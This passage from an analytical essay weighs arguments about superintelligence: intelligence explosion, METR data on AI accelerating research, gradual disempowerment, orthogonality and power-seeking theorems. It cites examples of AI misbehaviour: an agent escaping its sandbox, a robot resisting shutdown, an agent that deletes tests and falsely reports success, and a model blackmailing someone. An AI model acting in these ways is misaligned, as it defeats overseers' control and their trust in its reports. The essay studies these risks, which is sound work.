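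Believers and non-believers can both accept part of the Vatican's argument. A doctor who has been seriously ill may understand something about patients that a healthy colleague knows only from reading. But this example is better evidence that experience matters than that machines cannot have any. The Vatican relies on AI having no body, but engineers are already putting AI into robots. If the objection is that a machine has no inner life, no test of behaviour could settle it, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues leave the question to philosophers.

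The Vatican also has a moral reason for resisting the comparison. If intelligence is the ability to do useful work, and people's worth depends on their intelligence, then a machine that outperformed everyone would be worth more than they are, and people too ill or too young to work would be worth very little. The Vatican answers that human dignity doesn't depend on ability. This seems right, and people can agree without sharing its theology. A machine's superior performance would not by itself entitle it to rule people or replace them.

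Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, took up the same theme that June in a message to an AI conference in Rome. He warned against confusing access to data with intelligence, and quoted the note's description of intelligence as openness to life's ultimate questions.

Neither text forbids building more capable AI. The Vatican asks that people remain responsible for every decision made with AI and that the technology serve the common good. It says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have assigned them, but warns that people may become less able to control them as the systems learn more independently. On this account, a superintelligence might have far more power than any person without having any wisdom. A system that doesn't think or understand in the Vatican's sense could still design a weapon or, as OpenAI's agent did, escape from its sandbox.

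## Whether greater intelligence would bring greater power

Legg and Hutter's definition ties intelligence to power almost automatically, because it counts success at reaching goals as intelligence. It doesn't explain how a machine that is very good at thinking would come to control anything. People who expect this to happen usually reason that the machine would predict events better than people do, and so make better plans. Those plans would bring in money and new technology, which would lead to influence, and with enough influence the machine, or whoever directs it, would gain control.

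Making money, buying influence and gaining control also depend on things other than thinking. Suppose a machine forecasts wheat prices better than anyone else. To make money from its forecasts, it needs a trading account and people willing to trade with it, and they may stop once they notice that they always lose. To buy influence, it needs courts that enforce its contracts, or an owner who signs them. Control is harder still, because people have to keep obeying even when they don't want to, and a government that objected could freeze the account. A clever enough machine might find ways round these obstacles, but cleverness alone doesn't remove them.

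### What made people powerful

The usual evidence that greater intelligence brings greater power is the position of humans among animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival in the wild now depends largely on what people do with their forests. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees. If that difference gave one species of ape control over the others, a greater difference might give machines control over people.

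The main objection is that human power came from culture and cooperation as much as from individual brains. People had brains much like ours more than 100,000 years ago, and for nearly all the time since then they lived by hunting and gathering in small groups. The stock of knowledge and the number of people who worked together grew later. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), collects cases of explorers who starved where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, partly because they didn't know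 how to prepare a local plant that the Yandruwandha people ate safely.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a lone genius could think its way to world domination. It is weaker against the machines companies are building, which start with much of humanity's written culture and can share what they learn. Nielsen points out in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that anyone who can make one such mind can make a million and run each a thousand times faster. Together, these copies would do a billion years of thinking in a year, though they would waste most of it unless they were well organised.

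The people with the highest test scores don't generally rule the rest, which suggests that modest differences in intelligence matter less than position, money and allies. But humans' power over chimpanzees suggests that very large differences matter a great deal. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be far more intelligent than people, but it would begin in a weak position. It would run on chips and electricity that people supply, and people could turn it off, a kind of control that chimpanzees never had over humans.

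### A model of the intelligence explosion

AI systems already help to build their successors, while people still can't redesign their own brains. If each improvement sped up the next by enough, the result would be Good's intelligence explosion. A simple model shows how large that speedup would have to be.

Here, a doubling of capability means that AI research goes twice as fast. Progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, where a larger r means that the difficulty grows more slowly. Since researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. With r = 2, for example, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the research at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long.

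The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12. The last column adds a bottleneck by assuming that AI cannot speed up a fifth of the original research time.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 24 | 10.2 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 96 | 10.2 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 192 | 12 |
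| 6th | 2.1 | 12 | 384 | 15.3 |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Capability couldn't actually become infinite at that point, as the formula implies, so the sensible reading is that growth would be extremely fast until it met a limit the model leaves out. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take just under 40 months. When r is 0.5, the fourth doubling alone takes eight years, even though AI is improving AI the whole time. An explosion therefore requires r to be greater than 1, as well as AI that improves itself.

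The bottleneck limits the speed of research even when r is 2. If a fifth of the original research time is spent waiting, say for a factory to deliver chips, then research can go at most five times as fast, even if everything else is done instantly. The doublings speed up slightly, then slow down as the research keeps getting harder and its speed approaches that limit. An observer might easily mistake the first two or three doublings for the start of an explosion.

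In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improving AI is unlikely to produce explosive growth. Besides bottlenecks, he cites evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have calculated that continuing to double chip density at the same pace recently took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that progress gets harder, but not that it gets harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. Density doubled roughly 20 times over those decades, so the research effort rose by only about 16% per doubling, and in the model progress slows only if the effort more than doubles each time. Chip progress didn't become explosive because a denser chip does little of the research for the next one, whereas an AI researcher would do much more of the research for its successor.

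Thorstad also argues that abilities tend to grow much more slowly than the resources behind them. Chess programs gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles, so exponential growth in computing brings only steady growth in strength. This is a good reason not to treat "twice the research speed" as "twice as intelligent". Steady gains can still be decisive, however, since a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points in their games. Thorstad's last objection is that chips can't shrink forever and energy is finite. These limits must eventually stop the growth, but that could happen well above human level.

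### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Nobody can measure r directly, but several groups have measured how much AI contributes to AI research. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't how long a model works unaided. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to each project, so someone familiar with the work might be quicker.

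METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, had been doubling about every seven months, or roughly tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

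An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time, but so would more computing power or better training methods. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 to separate these causes, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI. The estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

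Outsiders can't check the strongest part of this case. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

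Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Leading part of the work doesn't by itself double the pace. If AI led a quarter of the research and did that quarter instantly, the rest would take as long as before, so the research would go only 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work, or also help people with the work they still lead.

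That work includes choosing which experiments to run. If a model could choose well enough to learn the same things from half as many experiments, a company that couldn't get more computers would gain almost as much as if it had doubled its supply.

METR has also tried to measure directly how much a better model helps a researcher. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between models released only months apart. However, the pilot tested only one task, with an easily measured result.

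Most of this evidence has the same weakness. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models on the outcome. METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

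AI performs worse on the companies' internal work than benchmarks suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal work.

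Much of this gap concerns reliability. An agent that can finish nearly half of the tasks that take hours may reach an 80% success rate only on very short ones. Where a program can check the result, a company can run the agent ten times and keep the best attempt, so failures use up only computing time. Where a person has to judge the result, failures also use up people's time, which then limits how much work gets done. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

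Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage and slightly strengthens the case for the others. A twofold speed-up with no change in the growth of computing rules out the view that scarce computing makes extra labour almost useless. In the table's terms, the part AI cannot speed up is less than half of the original research time. Computing could still become the bottleneck later, especially if some improvements only work in larger models that nobody can yet afford to train. Davidson concludes that an explosion may or may not happen. Even without an explosion, he says, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast,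 and he doesn't believe society could handle that.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same findings. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress from its earlier best sustained rate. The company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that r stays above 1 and no bottleneck appears. One doubling of the pace at one company is evidence for that assumption, but the table shows that the early doublings can settle little.

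### What more thinking cannot replace

A machine produced by an intelligence explosion would still need information about the world. The economists Dominitz and Manski give the example of an American election poll from May 2024. Of those who answered, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached answered. If we assume nothing about the rest, Trump's true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

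Pollsters usually assume that people who don't answer resemble those of the same age, sex and so on who do. A weaker assumption is more plausible but supports less precise conclusions. If support for Trump among people who didn't answer was within five percentage points of his support among those who did, the true figure was between about 49.5% and 59.3%, which leaves open whether he had a majority. Reasoning about the answers cannot show which assumption is right. Medicine has a similar problem, because no one can observe how a patient who took one treatment would have done on another.

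Dominitz and Manski add that even perfect calculation doesn't determine the right choice under uncertainty. Suppose plan A gains 10 if the economy grows and nothing if it shrinks, while plan B gains 4 either way. Someone who wants the best worst case chooses B. Someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret chooses A, because A can fall short of the better plan by at most 4, while B can fall short by 6. Economists have good arguments for each rule but don't agree on which is best. Dominitz and Manski say a future form of intelligence might find a better answer, but they see no sign that current methods are leading to one.

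These limits apply to people as well, so they cap a machine's advantage without removing it. They also apply to reasoning about fixed data, whereas an agent can collect more. It could telephone the people who hadn't answered, or look up how similar districts voted. Dominitz and Manski agree that a different kind of data can solve the problem when more of the same kind can't.

Chaos also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, since errors in the finest details grow faster. A superintelligence therefore couldn't work out a decade of politics in advance like a chess problem. But gaining power rarely requires such forecasts. A sailor who can't predict the waves an hour ahead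 can still reach harbour by correcting course. Similarly, a machine that noticed changes sooner and reacted faster than its rivals could succeed in a market or a war by adjusting its plans as it went.

Experiments take time however intelligent their designer is. Cells take time to divide, and a medical trial may have to follow patients for five years. A machine could save time by choosing better experiments, running many at once and simulating some of them, but the limit would still be much tighter in medicine than in programming, where an experiment may take seconds. It would slow some routes to power, such as those that depend on new drugs or materials, but would hardly affect the theft of money or secrets.

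In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They think institutions matter most, because the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon AI affects the world. Electric motors are a good precedent. Factory owners could buy them from the 1880s, but most of the gain in output came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them.

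This is probably right about hospitals, schools and most companies, which adopt a technology only when somebody decides to, but it is less reassuring about people who don't ask permission. A bank may take years to approve an AI system for its own use, while a thief can use the same system to attack the bank on the day the system is released. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that the risks are serious, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against them. Competition may also make institutions change faster than they used to, since a company that adopts AI slowly can lose customers to a faster competitor.

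### When people use the power

Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if every machine did what its user asked, because it would give people far more power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns machines that seek power for their own ends, which he thinks distracts people from this danger. People who find such machines implausible often dismiss the risk of catastrophe as well, which he thinks is a mistake.

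Nielsen starts from the fact that deep knowledge of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics and much of modern medicine possible, but also helped produce nuclear weapons. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a recipe exists. Nobody knows of one today. One candidate is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise. Some of the scientists working towards them publicly stopped once they understood the danger.

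A few people would use such a recipe if they had it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult made the nerve gas sarin, and its attacks killed dozens of people and harmed thousands. It fell far short of its aims partly because its members weren't competent enough, and Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would supply the competence they lacked.

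Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts this will last. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies will also want models without such restrictions. More fundamentally, Nielsen argues, understanding reality is a single clear target, while people disagree about what a model should refuse to reveal. He concludes that much work on making AI obedient and safe makes the products more useful, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities, and does little to make the world less vulnerable.

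The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that people have always dealt with new dangers as they arose, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and they would have AI to help them. He agrees that this will work for a while, but doubts whether institutions can keep up if abilities jump suddenly, and whether defence is always possible, since a simple weapon can be very hard to stop. The argument depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists, which nobody knows. A weaker version of the argument doesn't require one. The obedience of machines would itself be a danger if they made up a ruler's police and army, because the ruler wouldn't need the consent of officers or soldiers.

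### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. Voting and consumer choice give people some deliberate control, but being needed gives them influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.

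As AI replaces people in these roles, this influence weakens. If most of a government's revenue came from taxes on AI companies, the government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Some states that depend on oil revenue already treat their citizens this way. The effects can also spread from one part of society to another. Companies that depend less on workers can spend more on lobbying for laws that suit them, and can use AI to build public support for those laws. Each decision to hand work to AI may make sense to the person making it, because a firm that kept slower human managers would lose business to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could permanently leave humanity without power over its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died suddenly.

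One objection is that people would still own the machines and could still vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are very attentive to them. But pensioners live in countries that depend on workers, many of whom are their children, and nobody has seen how long voting rights last in a country that needs no human workers or soldiers. Another objection is that loyal AI advisers could help ordinary people defend their interests. They might well, if people with little money could afford advisers as good as those of large companies and governments.

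This argument requires only that AI become a cheaper substitute for people in most of the roles that give them influence. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even a single machine more intelligent than every person. A gradual loss of influence would leave more time to respond than a sudden takeover, but it might never reach a point at which most people agreed that it had gone too far. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence over time, for example by tracking the shares of the economy's income that go to human labour and to AI.

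## Whether a highly intelligent machine would have good goals

If a machine gained great power and nobody directed it, people's future would depend on its goals. Two of Bostrom's claims give reasons not to rely on high intelligence to bring good goals with it. Many people expect that it would, reasoning that if a brilliant woman spent her life counting grains of sand, her friends would think something had gone wrong, and that a cleverer mind should presumably see the pointlessness sooner.

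### Different goals, similar means

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. If someone saves up for a boat because she loves sailing, sailing is a final goal and saving is an instrumental one.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two perpendicular axes places no limit on its position on the other. "More or less" allows for a few self-defeating cases, such as an agent whose final goal is to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

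Chess programs show why the thesis is plausible. In a variant called losing chess, the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins. A programmer can use the same search method for chess and losing chess. Searching further ahead improves play in both, but no amount of improvement turns a program for one game into a program for the other. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the Earth, including its people, into paperclips. The thesis implies that such a machine is possible, not that it is likely. Developers therefore can't count on a machine's intelligence to give it good goals.

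Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, imagined a chess computer told to play as well as possible. It might work out that more processors and a secure electricity supply would improve its play, and that people could get in the way. Greater ability is also useful for most goals. So is keeping the goal unchanged, since an agent that stops wanting something will usually stop bringing it about.

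If both claims are true, a machine could be highly intelligent and indifferent to people, and it would still have reasons to take things they need.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for existential risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it roughly like this:

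1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises, but each for a different sense of "intelligence". The second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to any given goal. The first requires general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it. They argue that general intelligence includes goal reflection, the ability to judge one's own final goals and change them in response to reasons. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing. An agent that far exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to question its goals too, so the second premise is false of general intelligence.

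Müller and Cannon think the argument also fails if it uses the instrumental sense throughout. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To escape human control, a program would have to take account of the world outside the game, including its power supply and its opponent. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. In their view, a dangerous machine would need the general's kind of intelligence, which would also enable it to question whether its goals were worth pursuing.

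Their main example is an enormously improved Go player. People who warn about AI, they say, assume that some thoughts are accessible to it and others are not:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent. | It is more honourable to win by playing better. |
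| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. |

A machine that can work out everything in the left-hand column is reasoning about much more than the game of Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would not go on to work out what is in the right-hand column, and they call the line between the two "arbitrary".

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. But people who warn about AI rarely state or defend that view, and it would mean that calling human extinction a "risk" only expresses a preference. The second is to claim that a machine could see that its goal was bad and not be moved to change it. Müller and Cannon allow that this may be possible but want to see an argument for it. They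 don't conclude that AI is safe. They accept that a highly capable machine that doesn't reflect on its goals could do enormous damage, and they say their own reasoning may contain a mistake.

### Judging a goal by the goal one already has

The mathematician Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because all reasoning, including reasoning about goals, serves some goal.

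Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges which goal is better by the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its final goal after reflecting on it competently.

A machine with the goal of maximizing paperclips could still change that goal in special circumstances. Häggström imagines a far more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the first machine agrees, the more powerful one will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The first machine then rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips, so its reason for changing still comes from the old goal.

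Häggström finds the claim that some thoughts are not accessible to the Go player ambiguous, because "accessible" could mean that the machine can consider a thought or that it would accept it. The machine can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad without accepting that it is. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then the statement that killing everyone is bad is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, so the machine would reject it.

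Müller and Cannon's case therefore depends on whether "bad" can mean something that doesn't vary with the goals of whoever uses the word. Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone wants. Häggström explains that for realism to make the machine good, a sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to move the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims, so even someone inclined to believe each one should be less confident that all three are true. Häggström doubts them but admits that if they are all true, his argument mostly fails. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

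Even a machine that knew the moral truth and acted on it might be bad for people. Bostrom discussed the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. If that were true, such a machine might replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it.

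Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis is much less obvious for general intelligence than for instrumental intelligence. But the argument for risk still holds for a machine that can reflect, as long as reflection wouldn't reliably lead it to goals that people could accept. Nothing in the idea of general intelligence rules that out.

Human experience doesn't show whether a highly intelligent machine would have good goals. People revise their goals mostly by judging one against the others, as when an ambitious lawyer turns down a promotion because she also wants to see her children. A machine with a single final goal would have no other goal to judge it by. If it had many, it might reflect much as people do, but plenty of thoughtful people have reasoned their way into cruel politics.

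Häggström reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that falls between the two positions. A machine's goals might change as it reflects, then settle into one of a limited number of stable sets of goals. If so, developers would need to know which of these sets were good and give the machine initial goals close enough to one of them, but they wouldn't need to specify the right goals exactly.

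### Intelligence and wisdom

Another way to put Müller and Cannon's point is that a superintelligence ought to be wise as well as clever. In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Chang (2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether to pursue it at all. Chang gives the example of a programming agent told to clean up a project. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but without the tests its owners can no longer tell when it breaks.

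Chang proposes a separate layer of software above the part that pursues goals. Before the agent acts, this layer would have to determine how far ahead to consider consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible. In the example, it should stop the agent from deleting the tests.

An obvious objection is that an intelligent agent would consider these things anyway, since neglecting them leads to failure. Chang answers partly by citing the orthogonality thesis, but that won't persuade Müller and Cannon, who deny the thesis for general intelligence. Chang's evidence from existing models is more useful. Language models have become far more capable in three years, yet they still flatter their users and give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer. So at least some kinds of good judgement have not come automatically with greater ability.

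If wisdom has to be added separately, the layer that checks the machine's goals would reflect its designers' views about whose interests count, and those views could also be wrong. Defining superintelligence to include wisdom doesn't help, because a company could still build a machine with all the other abilities and no wisdom.

### Counting outcomes

The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals machines will have. Some researchers have tried to show that the answer hardly matters, because most goals would lead a machine to seek power. The best-known result is a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021).

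In a toy version, an agent chooses between shutdown and three other outcomes, and the one it chooses lasts forever. The rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, but we don't know which outcome gets which. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, or three cases out of four, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. The same is true of any four different rewards. If there were 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

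Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly the best future reward an agent can get from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. An agent that has shut down gets whatever reward shutdown carries, which averages 4.25. An agent that can still choose among A, B and C gets 10 in three cases out of four. In the fourth case, shutdown carries the 10, so the best the agent can get is 5. This agent averages 8.75, so by this measure it has about twice as much power as the one that has shut down.

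The full theorem covers long sequences of moves and agents that care less about later rewards than earlier ones. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the futures available in the first include a copy of all those in the second. Then the first action is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. Shutdown offers only one future, so almost any other action is best under at least as many arrangements as shutting down.

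### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this falls well short of what the argument for catastrophe needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them, that many intelligent agents would in fact pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first.

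Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want more money, but few are willing to rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

Thorstad raises several problems for the theorem. In the theorem, "power" means only the ability to get what one wants, so an agent whose sole aim was to save the whales would seek power too. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

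The theorem also relies on shuffling the rewards, which training does not do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but nobody who knew him would say he avoided becoming one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of ways to assign the values so that he prefers a crime, but it would not make him any more likely to commit one.

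One of his objections replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states, there are three outcomes elsewhere, and each of the 12 has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards, the highest falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the possible arrangements. The same counting method would then predict that most agents will choose to enter Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. If we reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between the nine states, we admit that the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will value.

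This is a convincing objection to using the theorem to predict what real machines will do. But the simpler reason for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on counting outcomes, since Russell's coffee robot can't do its job once it is off. Whether the robot would resist, and how hard, depends on what else it values. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, so the question is whether machines will have similar values.

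Thorstad thinks language models provide some evidence that highly intelligent machines would have good goals. Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with the same aim. Its answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that a machine of this kind wouldn't misunderstand the request as badly as Russell feared, but much weaker evidence about what the machine would do if it were running the trials.

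### Whether human writing passes on human values

GPT-4o could answer sensibly because it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that this kind of learning makes both of Bostrom's claims irrelevant to language models.

Heylighen starts from the fact that living things die unless they keep finding food and avoiding harm. Natural selection has given them internal checks that steer them away from danger. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Because organisms compete for resources, selection has also given many of them a drive to dominate their rivals. He sees nothing in AI that would produce such a drive, because technicians keep the electricity on and people select AI systems for being useful to them. He therefore expects these systems to be too submissive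 rather than too ambitious, and thinks they are more likely to flatter troubled users and worsen their delusions than to try to dominate people.

Heylighen then argues that language models learn values along with facts. A model is trained to predict how a text continues. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to continue with "wrong" than with "a type of motor sport", because of what people have written. It makes plans the same way. If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, he says, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible next step.

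His last argument is that a single-minded superintelligence couldn't think effectively. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10^88 possible chess games, too many for any computer to examine, and the real world offers far more possibilities. A mind therefore needs a sense of what is relevant. People get this from their many overlapping values, and language models get it from people. On this view, a machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would never finish listing the obstacles to making them, such as hurricanes and nesting birds.

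Heylighen is probably right that machines won't inherit an animal's appetite for dominance unless someone builds it in. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that appetite, since it concerns what an agent would need for almost any goal. The argument about relevance would also rule out chess programs, which pursue a single goal and beat every human player without examining all possible games. They estimate which positions look promising and ignore the rest. A machine could also know what matters to people without sharing their concerns, as successful con artists do.

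Heylighen's account of training also leaves out an important method that developers now use, rewarding models for completing tasks. This can reinforce a step because it worked, even if no decent author would have written it. Heylighen discusses rewards mainly as a way of teaching models to please people. Yet he grants that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence and use it to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on additional safety training to prevent this. If learning from human writing reliably filtered out unethical means, that safety training would be much less necessary.

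### The case that training produces unintended goals

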